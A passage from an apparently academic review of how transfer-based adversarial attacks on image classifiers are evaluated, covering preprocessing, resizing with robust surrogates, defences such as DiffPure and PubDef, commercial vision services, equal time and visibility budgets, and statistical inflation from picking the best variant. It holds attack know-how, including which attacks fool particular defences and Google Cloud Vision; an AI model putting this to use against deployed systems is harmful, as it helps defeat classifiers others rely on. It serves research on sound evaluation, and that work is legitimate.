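Standard preprocessing for ResNet-50 resizes an image to 256 × 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224. Resizing blurs the attacker's changes, and cropping removes 23% of the area they cover. Li and colleagues found that many papers pass the altered image straight to the victim model or only resize it.

Victim accuracy was 86.16% without this preparation and 87.79% with it, so I-FGSM's success rate fell from 13.84% to 12.21%. The difference looks small because I-FGSM rarely succeeds, but the preparation removed about 12% of its successes. Attackers can't copy the victim's routine because they don't know what it is. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers resize images to suit the surrogate and leave out the crop.

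Differences in code can have a much larger effect. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) ran MI from the same surrogate against the same victim, Swin-B, in two public code libraries. The success rate was 68.6% in one and 42.2% in the other, a gap of 26 points, which is larger than most of the gaps between different attacks in this literature. The libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preparation, and Jiang and Chen did not test how much each contributes.

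### When resizing weakens the attack

Jiang and Chen found that the effect of DI, the random resizing and padding that did best in the retest with equal copies, depends on how the surrogate was trained. With an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate, adding DI to MI raised average success on four victims from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it lowered success from 76.0% to 65.7%. All four victims were ordinary models, so the drop comes from the surrogate's robust training.

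They then varied only the strength of the adversarial training. The first column gives the largest pixel change in the surrogate's training images, on the 0 to 255 scale, and the second and third give success without and with DI.

| Training strength of the surrogate | Swin-B as victim | ViT-B as victim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% → 54.2% | 34.4% → 50.4% |
| 0.5 | 88.4% → 82.9% | 91.8% → 91.1% |
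| 1 | 86.0% → 79.1% | 90.0% → 90.1% |
| 2 | 78.4% → 65.9% | 87.8% → 82.1% |
| 4 | 62.2% → 51.3% | 78.8% → 71.4% |
| 8 | 44.4% → 37.8% | 62.6% → 52.9% |

DI becomes harmful somewhere between ordinary training and adversarial training at a strength of 2, depending on the victim. On Swin-B, very mild adversarial training of the surrogate raised MI's success by 47 points, more than doubling it, while adding DI to the ordinary surrogate raised it by 13 points.

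The explanation that Jiang and Chen offer starts with noise in the gradient. In an ordinary model, the gradient changes a lot when the pixel values change slightly, and averaging over differently resized images removes some of that noise. A robust model has a steadier gradient, so resizing has little noise to remove and mostly pushes the attack off course. They measure steadiness by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradients at $K=5$ slightly noisy copies of it:

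$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(x),\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x+\xi_k)\big)$$

A value of 1 means that the gradients all point the same way. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored about 0.65 and the robust one 0.98. Jiang and Chen fixed a cut-off of 0.92 in advance and predicted that DI would lower success for any surrogate above it. The predicted direction was right for all seven new ImageNet surrogates, though one effect was too small to distinguish from zero. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small images, it was right for only three of seven, but DI changed success by at most 1.5 points. Knowing how a surrogate was trained works as well as the measurement, and each was right in 21 of 27 cases. The explanation is also incomplete, because the surrogate with a training strength of 8 has a noisy gradient and DI still lowered its success.

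Most of the harm comes from resizing, which alone weakened the attack by 9.7 points across the robust surrogates, compared with 2.3 for random shifting. This may help explain a result from TA-Bench, whose strong base attack includes both. The strong base lowered victim accuracy by 52 points with an ordinary ResNet-50, but by only 4.5 with RFA's adversarially trained one. Running the strong base on RFA without DI would show how much of the difference is due to resizing.

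Adding DI can also change how other attacks rank. Jiang and Chen ran ten attacks from the robust surrogate against Swin-B, with and without DI, and found that it weakened all ten by different amounts. Without DI, SIA ranked first at 46.1% and VT with momentum ranked fourth at 42.6%. With DI, VT with momentum ranked first at 42.0% and SIA ranked fifth at 40.4%. The gaps among the top five are too small to establish a new order, but SIA clearly lost its lead.

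Always using DI with the robust surrogate can make a defence look stronger than it is. With DI on, the attack fooled Swin-B 55.5% of the time, so an evaluator would report 44.5% accuracy under attack. With DI off, the accuracy was 31.4%. The extra 13 points come from a poor choice of attack settings, not from Swin-B's robustness. Many attack recipes include DI by default, so this mistake is easy to make, but running the attack both with and without DI takes little extra effort and guards against it.

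### Defences that had faced only weak attacks

The same mistake has a longer history. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, separated a defence's accuracy under the attack someone happened to use from its accuracy under the worst possible change within the budget:

$$\text{hidden weakness}=\text{accuracy under the attack used}-\text{accuracy in the worst case}$$

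Nobody can compute the worst case exactly, but a stronger attack shows that the hidden weakness is at least a certain size. They repeated the original style of test for several defences and then attacked each one more directly:

| Defence | Images and budget | Original style of test | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network trained to remove alterations (the denoiser) | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% |
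| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more typical pixel values | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | Under 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | About 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | 47% |

The original tests of the first four defences were transfer attacks, which used images computed on the undefended model or on a simplified copy of the defended one. Such images can fail because the surrogate lacks the defence, even if the defended model has many weaknesses of its own. The stronger attacks computed gradients through the whole defended model or estimated them from its outputs.

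A transfer attacker can do neither, so the last column doesn't show that these defences were useless against transfer attacks. The denoiser had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks whose makers had no access to it. Uesato and colleagues showed only that surviving a few transfer attacks is poor evidence of robustness.

Later transfer attacks still fooled these defences. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, DI images made on ResNet-50 fooled the same denoiser 98.9% of the time and the resizing defence every time. The larger perturbation budget, 16 instead of 2, is probably the main reason, since plain PGD also fooled them 84.5% and 98.2% of the time.

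### DiffPure, PubDef and adversarial training

Zhao and colleagues also tested newer defences, again with a budget of 16 and mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Two of these defences, the noise-based DiffPure and the trained network NRP, clean an image before classification. PubDef, the model built to resist transfer, learned from attacks on 24 public models. CDA and GAPF are generation-based attacks.

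| Attack | DenseNet-121, undefended | Adversarial training | NRP | DiffPure | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 22.1% | 78.9% | 13.1% | 48.7% |
| DI | 99.0% | 22.9% | 81.4% | 16.1% | 85.5% |
| RFA | 77.7% | 62.0% | 21.0% | 69.4% | 62.7% |
| CDA | 99.2% | 26.0% | 3.9% | 62.0% | 98.1% |
| GAPF | 99.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.9% | 99.3% |

Most attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against DiffPure, but RFA reached 69.4% and CDA 62.0%. Testing with only PGD and DI would have made the defence look excellent, and Zhao and colleagues say that it gives a false sense of security. They attribute the pattern to the texture of the alterations. DiffPure works with fine random noise and removes fine-grained changes well, but leaves smooth patterns such as CDA's in place. NRP has the opposite weakness because it learned from smooth patterns. It stops CDA almost completely but lets most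 of DI's images through, so an evaluator could make either defence look good by choosing which attack to test.

RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, shows most clearly how an attack's ranking can depend on the victim. It did slightly worse than PGD on the undefended DenseNet-121 but beat it by 40 points on the adversarially trained victim, where PGD and DI scored close to the victim's ordinary error rate. Attackers who expect an adversarially trained victim therefore have good reason to use an adversarially trained surrogate, even if it does worse in an ordinary benchmark.

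The attacks tested against PubDef succeeded between 47.0% and 99.3% of the time, which looks bad for a defence against transfer. But PubDef's designers had used a budget of 4, a quarter of the one here. The table shows that PubDef fails against large alterations, but gives little evidence about the smaller ones its designers used.

### Commercial services

Zhao et al. and Li et al. both assume that the surrogate and the victim were trained on the same public dataset. A company's classifier may have been trained on different images with different labels. Zhao et al. tested one such system, Google Cloud Vision, with 100 images per attack and counted a success whenever its top label changed.

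PGD succeeded 55% of the time, MI and VT 61%, DI 65%, Admix 67%, RFA 77%, CDA 86% and GAPF 94%. Attacks computed on public models can therefore affect a commercial service, and the generation-based attacks again did best. But with 100 images, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The test separates GAPF from DI but can't rank DI, VT and Admix, so it neither confirms nor contradicts DI's lead over the other two on public classifiers.

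The definition of success is also loose. Commercial services use many overlapping labels, so a change from one accurate label to another would count as a success. This might explain why plain PGD scored 55% on Google's service but only 21.2% on a public vision transformer. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control because it would show how often labels change without an attack.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) addressed this problem more directly. It covered four commercial platforms, two tasks (recognising objects and classifying gender) and 180 combinations of attack settings. A platform may return several labels for one image, and its labels may not match the dataset's, so the study adapted the usual success measures. On average the attacks did poorly, but some choices worked reliably, such as the one-step FGSM for object recognition. Some but not all laboratory findings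 held on the commercial platforms.

FGSM's good results fit the early finding that it transfers better than I-FGSM despite being cruder. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that the study used only attacks published before 2017, so its low average does not show what current attacks can do. The 2026 targeted attack described earlier fooled six commercial models most of the time.

None of these tests shows whether the ranking of attacks on ImageNet classifiers also holds on commercial systems. Finding out would require running the same attacks on both, with enough images to tell the attacks apart. Using 1,000 images per attack instead of 100 would cut the margin of error on Google's service from about 9 points to 3, which is still larger than the gap between Admix and DI.

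## Unequal running time, access and visibility

Two attacks can be tested on the same victim models under unequal conditions. One may have used better surrogates, been allowed to query the victim, run for longer or altered the inputs more conspicuously, and readers can't tell from the success rate alone.

### An older attack with its rival's surrogates

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks, which don't use the victim's weights. Transfer attacks are one kind. Others query the victim and adjust the image based on its output. Suya and colleagues sorted the attacks by whether the attacker can query the victim, whether the victim returns scores or only a label, how much data the attacker holds, and how closely that data matches the victim's training data. They found that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones that had less access to the victim or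 less data.

Their test case was ODS-RGF, a 2020 attack that estimates the victim's gradient by changing the image in various directions and measuring how the victim's scores change. It uses four surrogates to pick the directions. Its inventors had compared it with Square Attack, which makes random changes, keeps those that help and uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack a simple way to use the same four surrogates. They first computed transfer images on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images that failed to fool the victim, and called this combination Hybrid-Square.

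| Attack | Uses the four surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate models, needs about half as many queries as the older Square Attack does without them. When Square Attack also has surrogates, it needs less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries and succeeds slightly more often.

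Most of that saving probably comes from transfer. If every image that failed to transfer took Square Attack's usual 2,317 queries, an average of 117 would mean that about 95% of the images fooled the victim model straight away. ODS-RGF could start from the same transfer images, but Suya and colleagues report no such run. Their result overturns the claim that ODS-RGF made the best use of the surrogates, though it doesn't show which of the two search methods is better. Suya had an interest in the outcome, having co-written the 2020 paper that introduced the hybrid idea. But that paper appeared before ODS-RGF, so the ODS-RGF team could have run the same comparison.

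The strongest competing attack sometimes needs less access. Suya and colleagues studied targeted attacks on a victim model that returns only its top label and that label's score. Their adaptation of Square Attack clearly beat NES, the only earlier attack designed for this setting, but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label. An attacker who can see the score can also run SignFlip, so a fair comparison at any level of access should include attacks that need less.

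Knowledge about the victim is another form of access. Jalwana (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that giving the attacker prior knowledge leads researchers to overestimate transfer. This knowledge can raise every attack's score, but it distorts a ranking only if some attacks depend on it more than others.

### Thirty minutes for every batch

Suya and colleagues equalized clock time rather than the number of gradient computations, which the retests described earlier had equalized. They chose 11 attacks built on I-FGSM that spanned a wide range of speeds, and computed altered images on four convolutional networks at once. The victims were four other convolutional networks and two adversarially trained ones. The test used 100 ImageNet images that all the victims classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 16.

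Every attack ran on the same machine, which had an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card and was running no other jobs. Each attack processed five images at a time and had 30 minutes per batch, or six minutes per image and ten hours for the whole set.

The clearest changes came in targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, for which the usual length was 40 steps:

- MIDI, whose name suggests momentum combined with DI's resizing, rose from under 20% success to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. It got there in less time than Admix needed for 40 steps.
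- SMIMI, which combines ordinary momentum with gradient information from different regions of the image, rose from about 75% to about 85%.
- SMI, the version of SMIMI without ordinary momentum, was slightly ahead of MIDI when both ran for 100 steps. But MIDI is nearly twice as fast, so it completed about twice as many steps in the same time and overtook SMI.

With only 100 images, small differences between these attacks could be due to chance, but MIDI's rise of about 60 points is far too large for that.

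Running an attack for longer doesn't always help. SMIMI's success against an adversarially trained Inception-v3 peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates kept rising until the end of the run. Success on the surrogates was also a poor guide, because it reached almost 100% immediately, while success on the victim was still low. A transfer attacker who can't query the victim therefore can't reliably tell when to stop.

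Researchers who report the highest point on each curve assume the attacker has knowledge of the victim. Reporting success at a time limit fixed in advance avoids this, and plotting the whole curve lets readers check other limits. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until success levels off, but researchers should judge when that happens using models that don't count towards the final score.

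### What clock time measures

The number of gradient computations captures only part of an attack's running time. It leaves out the time spent transforming images and choosing among transformations, and it doesn't reflect that a forward and backward pass takes longer through a large surrogate network than through a small one. Clock time includes all of this, which matters to an attacker with a deadline.

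Running time also depends on the hardware. Two attacks might each compute 200 gradients per image, one using ten steps with 20 copies of the image and the other using 200 steps with one copy. A large graphics card can process the 20 copies together, perhaps in little more time than one copy, so the ten-step attack may finish a single image many times sooner. On a small card that handles one copy at a time, the two attacks take about equally long. The ten-step attack's advantage also shrinks when the attacker has many images, because the 200-step attack can then process different images together on the large card.

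The batch size matters for the same reason. Suya and colleagues used batches of five so that even the attacks that need the most memory would fit on the card. An attack that needs little memory might process 20 images in nearly the same time as five, which would cut its measured time per image to about a quarter. A fixed batch size therefore favours attacks that use a lot of memory. Letting each attack use its own best batch size would be fairer to an attacker with many images.

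An attack's implementation can change both its running time and its success rate. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that public libraries often contain reimplemented attacks that nobody has checked against the originals, which leads to bugs or unnoticed losses in performance. They add that tests enforce limits on computation inconsistently. Slow code puts an attack at a disadvantage under a time limit, and bugs can lower its success rate whatever the limit.

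Suya and colleagues see merits in both time and operation counts, but say they chose time because the resources used by each part of an attack are hard to standardize across different hardware. That difficulty also makes running times from two papers nearly impossible to compare, whereas a count of gradient computations doesn't depend on the machine. The safest course is to report both measures, state the GPU and batch size, and rerun competing attacks on the same machine instead of copying their published times. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report success, minutes and graphics memory together for different numbers of surrogates, so readers can see how much time and memory each additional surrogate requires.

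The ranking of attacks that query the victim can depend on whether queries or time is scarcer. On Inception-v3, with a victim that returned only labels, BayesOpt fooled more images than RayS when few queries were allowed. But BayesOpt chooses each query by building a statistical model of the earlier answers, which is slow, and RayS did far better when Suya and colleagues plotted success against local running time. An attacker who pays for each query or fears detection has reason to choose BayesOpt, while one with free queries and a slow computer would do better with RayS.

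In the same experiments, Square Attack's first query, which adds random noise before the attack receives any feedback from the victim model, fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of the images. An untargeted attack that reaches 40% after a few queries is therefore only slightly better than random noise.

### Queries that refine an ensemble

Some attacks combine several surrogates with a small number of queries. They give each surrogate $f_i$ a weight $w_i$ and look for an altered image $x'$ that maximizes

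$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_i(x'),y\big).$$

The attacker then sends the image to the victim. If the image fails, the attacker uses the victim's output to change the weights or other settings and computes a new image. The attacker hopes this will make the weighted surrogates behave more like the victim.

In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works, giving the attacks the same query budgets. The benchmark covers 15 attacks and 11 victim models. Its 17 settings (the abstract's count) use small CIFAR-10 images and larger ImageNet ones. Brau and colleagues list eight attacks, dating from 2019 to 2025, as using query refinement. Six of these had used three or four surrogates, DSWEA had used ten and BASES 20.

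The benchmark addresses three weaknesses in the earlier tests of these attacks:

| Weakness of earlier tests | What the benchmark added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates similar to the victim | Surrogates from other model families | Success fell sharply |
| Victims that are easy to fool | Robust victims | Fooling them remains an open problem |
| No check on whether refinement helps | Query-free attacks and an equally weighted average of the surrogates | Refinement brought little or no benefit |

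Brau and colleagues found that the existing methods did worse than the baselines in all the scenarios. They also found that a version that never updated the weights, and queried the victim only to check whether an image had worked, outperformed the refinement strategies.

This makes sense, because a query has two uses. It tells the attacker how to improve the next image, and it tells them whether they can stop. The second use is valuable even if the attacker learns nothing else. Suppose that each new attempt has a 30% chance of fooling the victim, independently of the others. After $Q$ attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is

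$$1-(1-0.3)^Q,$$

which is 83% for five attempts. In practice, attempts on the same image are not independent. If 30% of images always work and the rest never do, five attempts still give 30%. Real attacks fall somewhere between these extremes, so a fair baseline for an attack with five queries is a query-free attack with five different tries.

In BASES, for example, the refinement may contribute little. In targeted tests by its inventors, it fooled the victim model on 97% to 100% of images, depending on the choice of label, with a median of one query. At least half of the images therefore worked on the first attempt, before any output from the model could have changed the weights.

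The result applies only to attacks that adjust an ensemble with a few queries, so it doesn't show that queries are useless in general. Hybrid-Square fooled the victim on every image, including those where transfer had failed, but it could use hundreds or thousands of queries on a difficult image.

The benchmark's second score, the average number of queries per success, can make a stronger attack look less efficient. Suppose that attack A fools the victim on 50 of 100 images with one query each and never fools it on the rest. Attack B fools it on the same 50 images with one query each and on 40 more with 20 queries each. B's average is (50 + 800) / 90, or 9.4 queries, against 1 for A. Plotting success against the number of queries would avoid this problem.

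### Similar surrogates and weak victims

Brau and colleagues conclude that similarity between the surrogates and the victim explains most of the gains in earlier work, and that attack design explains less. If all the surrogates belong to the victim's family, an image that fools them will often fool the victim whatever the weights are. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues offers some support, since ensemble attacks did consistently well on convolutional victims but their results on transformers were less predictable.

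A larger set of surrogates is also more likely to include a model similar to the victim. If one in five available models were similar enough, three random surrogates would include at least one of them 49% of the time, and 20 would do so 99% of the time. A comparison between BASES with 20 surrogates and another attack with three would therefore reflect differences in the surrogates as well as the methods. To isolate the effect of the methods, a researcher should give both attacks the same surrogates. Testing each attack with several sets, some with no model similar to the victim, would show how much the result depends on similarity.

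Weak victim models inflated the earlier results even more. BASES had fooled ordinary models more than 95% of the time with fewer than five queries on average. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran it against models trained to resist attacks, and it fooled the most robust ones only 1.26% of the time. Using robust surrogates raised this about tenfold, to 12.55%. Differences between attacks are as hard to see at success rates this low as at rates near 100%, so they show most clearly on victims that attacks fool about half of the time.

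### Visibility under one pixel limit

Researchers usually try to keep visibility equal across attacks by limiting how much any pixel may change. To test whether this is enough, Zhao and colleagues compared attacks under the same limit, using five measures of how noticeable an alteration is and a user study in which people judged the quality of the altered images. Almost all the transfer attacks were more noticeable than PGD on all five measures. The attacks also differed greatly from one another on the measures and in the user study.

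A simple calculation shows how far apart two alterations can be under one limit. With the usual ten steps of 1.6, a pixel moves by the full 16 if its gradient never changes sign. If the signs are random, the steps partly cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) change is

$$1.6\times\sqrt{10}\approx5.1.$$

Both attacks respect the limit, but the first makes changes about three times as large. Image engineers often express such differences as a peak signal-to-noise ratio,

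$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{root-mean-square change}},$$

where a higher value means a fainter change. The first alteration scores 24 decibels and the second 34. Real attacks fall between these cases, but momentum and averaging over copies both make the signs agree more from step to step. They probably push more pixels to the limit, which would help explain why transfer attacks tend to be easier to see than PGD.

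Part of their higher success could then come from making larger changes overall. On commercial platforms, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* found a correlation of about 0.8 between an alteration's overall size and the misclassification rate, and almost none for the largest change to any single pixel. But size can't be the whole explanation, because when Li and colleagues limited the overall size, their strongest combination still beat I-FGSM by a wide margin.

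The overall size of a perturbation is also an imperfect measure of its visibility. People notice a faint pattern more easily in a clear sky than in grass, and a blotchy texture looks different from fine grain. A measure that only adds up pixel changes misses both effects, which is a good reason to use several measures and to ask people whether they can see the changes.

An alteration that people don't notice may still reveal which attack produced it. Zhao and colleagues could distinguish images made by different attacks from their visual features alone, and different attacks also produced different patterns of wrong labels in the victim models. A defender might use either clue to identify the attack, so an attacker who wants to avoid this would need to compare attacks on traceability as well as visibility.

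### Comparing success at equal visibility

Suppose that at a pixel limit of 16, attack A succeeds on 90% of images with a root-mean-square change of 12, and attack B succeeds on 80% with a change of 8. Neither is clearly better, since A succeeds more often but its changes are more visible. A researcher can compare them at equal visibility by lowering A's pixel limit until its root-mean-square change is also 8. B is better at that level if A's success rate falls to 75%, but A is better if its rate falls only to 85%.

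Repeating this at several levels gives a curve for each attack. For a visibility measure $V$, on which higher values mean a more noticeable change, and a pixel limit $\epsilon$, the curve for attack $a$ is

$$S_a^*(v)=\max_{\epsilon:\;V_a(\epsilon)\le v}S_a(\epsilon).$$

A curve of success against visibility shows the highest success that an attack can reach without exceeding each visibility $v$. When two attacks' curves cross, the choice between them depends on how closely someone will inspect the images. Researchers should also match visibility image by image, or at least report its spread, because an attack with low average visibility may leave glaring changes in a few images.

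If two visibility measures rank the attacks in opposite orders, a user study can help decide between them. It should use images at matched success rates and hide from participants which attack made them. The task should also match what the defender would see. Someone who sees only the altered image will miss changes that are obvious beside the original, so a side-by-side test suits cases where the defender has both versions.

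The researcher can also limit running time and queries, give every attack the same surrogates and compare success at equal visibility. Attacks designed to be faint, such as DiffAttack and AI-FGTM, might then rank higher than they did in the 2026 retest by Wang and colleagues, which ranked attacks by success alone.

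## Choosing the best of many variants without misleading readers

A researcher can favour one of two attacks by trying many variants of it and publishing the best, even when both attacks have the same surrogates, running time and visibility. Trying many variants is sensible, since an attacker would do it too. But the highest of many measured scores is usually too high, and readers can't allow for this unless they know how many variants the researcher tried.

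### Cherry-picking and honest tuning

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) defines cherry-picking as choosing, deliberately or at random, a few datasets that may not represent the rest, so a researcher can do it by accident. For transfer attacks, cherry-picking means presenting selected results as if they represented all the results.

Choosing among variants is honest tuning when the researcher chooses on data that play no part in the final score, tunes the rivals just as hard and reports what was tried. It also helps to ask whether a real attacker could have made the same choice. Attackers know their own surrogate, so they can switch off DI's resizing when that surrogate is adversarially trained, but they can't pick the best number of steps for each unknown victim because they can't see how it responds.

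| Choice | How it can make a new attack look better |
|---|---|
| Variant | Reporting only the base attacks that gain most from the new component |
| Settings | Tuning the new attack and leaving its rivals at their defaults |
| Surrogate | Reporting the model from which the new attack transfers best |
| Victims | Leaving out models that resist the new attack |
| Steps | Stopping where the new attack peaks, even if its rivals peak elsewhere |
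| Baselines | Leaving out the strongest or most similar rival |

A new component tested with four base attacks, three settings, four surrogates and three step counts has 144 possible results. If the results table has room for four of eight victim models, there are 70 ways to choose them, which raises the total to 10,080.

### How far the best score overstates an attack

Suppose that every variant of an attack has a true success rate of 60%, and a researcher tests each on 1,000 images. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

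$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{1000}}\approx1.5\text{ points.}$$

If $K$ variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the best measured score is on average $\kappa_K$ standard errors above the true score, where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. $\kappa_K$ is about 1.87 for 20 variants and 2.95 for 384, the calculated size of TA-Bench's grid. The best of 20 will therefore score about 63%, and the best of 384 about 64.6%.

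In practice the errors aren't independent, because all the variants usually attack the same images. An unusually easy set of images raises every score, which doesn't help any one variant reach the top. If $a$ is the share of images on which two variants have the same outcome (both succeed or both fail), and this share is the same for every pair, the expected inflation is

$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{2N}}.$$

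| Images on which two variants agree | Best of 20 | Best of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% (independent outcomes) | 62.9% | 64.6% |
| 85% | 61.6% | 62.6% |
| 95% | 60.9% | 61.5% |

Agreement of 85% is realistic for image classifiers. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Attack variants that differ only in their momentum rule may well agree more often. But testing the variants on the same images reduces only the advantage of the selected variant. If the images are unusually easy, all the scores are still too high.

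Real differences between variants also reduce the inflation, because the best score then owes less to luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, the best candidate's score is too high by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

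If 20 variants have measured scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, then a quarter of the variance is noise. The best variant scores about 5.6 points above the average, and only 1.4 of those points are due to luck.

Selection can mislead even when there is only one variant, if a researcher publishes it only when it beats the baseline. The same paper considers a change that makes a method worse by one standard error. When such a change measures as an improvement, the measured gain overstates the true effect by 1.53 standard errors on average, or 2.3 points if the standard error is 1.5 points.

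A fresh test set removes this inflation. If the researcher runs the variant that scored 64.6% on 1,000 new images, the expected score is 60%, because those images had no influence on the choice. This works only once, because a researcher who runs five equally good finalists on the new images and reports the best is selecting again, and the score will be up to 1.8 points too high.

Mania and colleagues cite research in which new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 revealed little or no overfitting, even though researchers had reused the old ones for years. This is reassuring, but less so for transfer attacks, because attack papers often use 1,000 images, compared with 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, which makes their standard errors about seven times as large.

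### Repeated runs and new victims

Repeating an attack on the same images doesn't measure the error that comes from the choice of images. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the retest with equal copies, 16 of the 23 attacks gave identical results in all five runs because they involve no randomness. With a success rate of 60% on 1,000 images, such an attack still has a standard error of 1.5 points from the choice of images.

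TA-Bench's three best combinations differ only in their momentum rule, and the first (with PI) beat the third (with MI) by 0.04 points. In the results Li and colleagues printed for each surrogate, PI did better than MI with six of the ten surrogates and worse with four, and the differences ranged from 0.53 points in PI's favour to 0.68 in MI's. If we treat the ten surrogates as a rough sample, the 0.04-point gap has a standard error of about 0.14, so it is little evidence that PI is better.

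Luck can't explain the winning combination's 49-point lead over I-FGSM, though. With 5,000 images, the best of 384 equally good, independent variants would score only about 2 points above its true success rate on a single victim model.

Testing more victims can improve an estimate of average victim accuracy far more than testing more images. In the SGM test described earlier, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, victim accuracy ranged from 2.72% on VGG-19 to 48.32% on ViT-B. If the nine victims are treated as a random sample of possible victims, the standard error of their average is 5.6 points. The choice of the 5,000 images contributes at most 0.7 points.

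In TA-Bench, for example, SE led LinBP by only 0.2 points on the original victims, which were also used for tuning. On the 15 held-out victims, it trailed LinBP by 5.6 points and fell to fifth place.

The new victims were 52.65% accurate under the winning combination, compared with 42.42% for the original ones. I-FGSM was also less effective against the new victims, so the 10-point difference doesn't measure how much selection inflated the original result. Of the attacks in the grid, Li and colleagues reported held-out results only for this combination and I-FGSM, so readers can't tell whether another combination would have beaten it on the new victims.

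### Selection in other areas of machine learning

Research on selection in other areas can't show how large the problem is for transfer attacks, but it offers measurements and methods that researchers could reuse.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used a bootstrap to estimate selection inflation on 14 benchmarks for large language models. They repeatedly drew tasks at random from each benchmark and ranked the models again after each draw. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, each draw took 268 tasks, with repeats allowed. They measured how far the winner's score in each draw exceeded its score on the full benchmark, averaged this over 5,000 draws and scaled the result down to allow for the smaller sample.

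The two tied leaders on that benchmark scored 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. Across the 14 benchmarks, top scores were inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Their correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. They also replaced the single winner with tiers of statistically indistinguishable models, and put 13 of SWE-bench Verified's 173 models in the top tier. The method would suit attack variants too, if researchers keep the result for every image.

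Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, studied a different problem, which is that the better of two methods can depend on how many settings a researcher tries. They proposed reporting the expected best score after $n$ random tries,

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\Big(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\Big),$$

where $\hat P$ is the share of all measured scores at or below (or strictly below) $v$. In one test, they tried 50 settings each for logistic regression and a convolutional network that classified sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten tries, and the network with more. Dodge and colleagues also checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. While 74% gave at least some of the best settings, only 10% said how many settings the researchers had tried.

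Suppose that attack A scores 52%, 55%, 57%, 58% and 64% with five different settings, while attack B scores 58%, 59%, 59%, 60% and 60%. B is better for an attacker who tries one random setting, averaging 59.2% against 57.2%, but A is better for one who can try all five. With two tries, the formula puts B ahead by 59.6% to 59.4%, but it allows the same setting to be picked twice. If the two settings must differ, A leads by 59.9% to 59.7%.

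*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the original estimate is biased and derived an unbiased one. However, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimates and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. Publishing all the scores lets readers use whichever estimate they prefer.

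In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim measured the effect of tuning directly on test data. Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together, and most papers had checked test accuracy during training and reported the best value. Many had also copied low scores for two 2006 baselines instead of running good versions of them. Musgrave and colleagues tuned each of 14 methods for 50 rounds on separate validation data, then ran each ten times with its best settings.

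In the retest, with fair tuning, the large gains that newer papers had claimed mostly disappeared. On a dataset of bird photographs, one of the 2006 baselines scored highest on the standard accuracy measure, at 68.1%. On the two other datasets, the best newer method still led that baseline by 3 to 4 points, well beyond the reported uncertainty, so some of the progress was real.

Roque and colleagues measured how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's ranking. They ran 13 forecasting methods on a common collection of datasets and looked for the selection that most favoured each method. With four chosen datasets, 46% of the methods could look like the best and 77% could reach the top three. With six, 77% could still reach the top three. These figures don't measure how often researchers select datasets this way. Anyone with a table of attack scores could make the same calculation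 for victim models by counting how many attacks rank first on some set of four.

A deliberately bad idea can look good in the same way. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a method that throws away the first quarter of every time series before comparing them. The method beat the baseline on all 20 datasets its inventors chose to show, but not on the archive as a whole.

### When the best attack per image is fair

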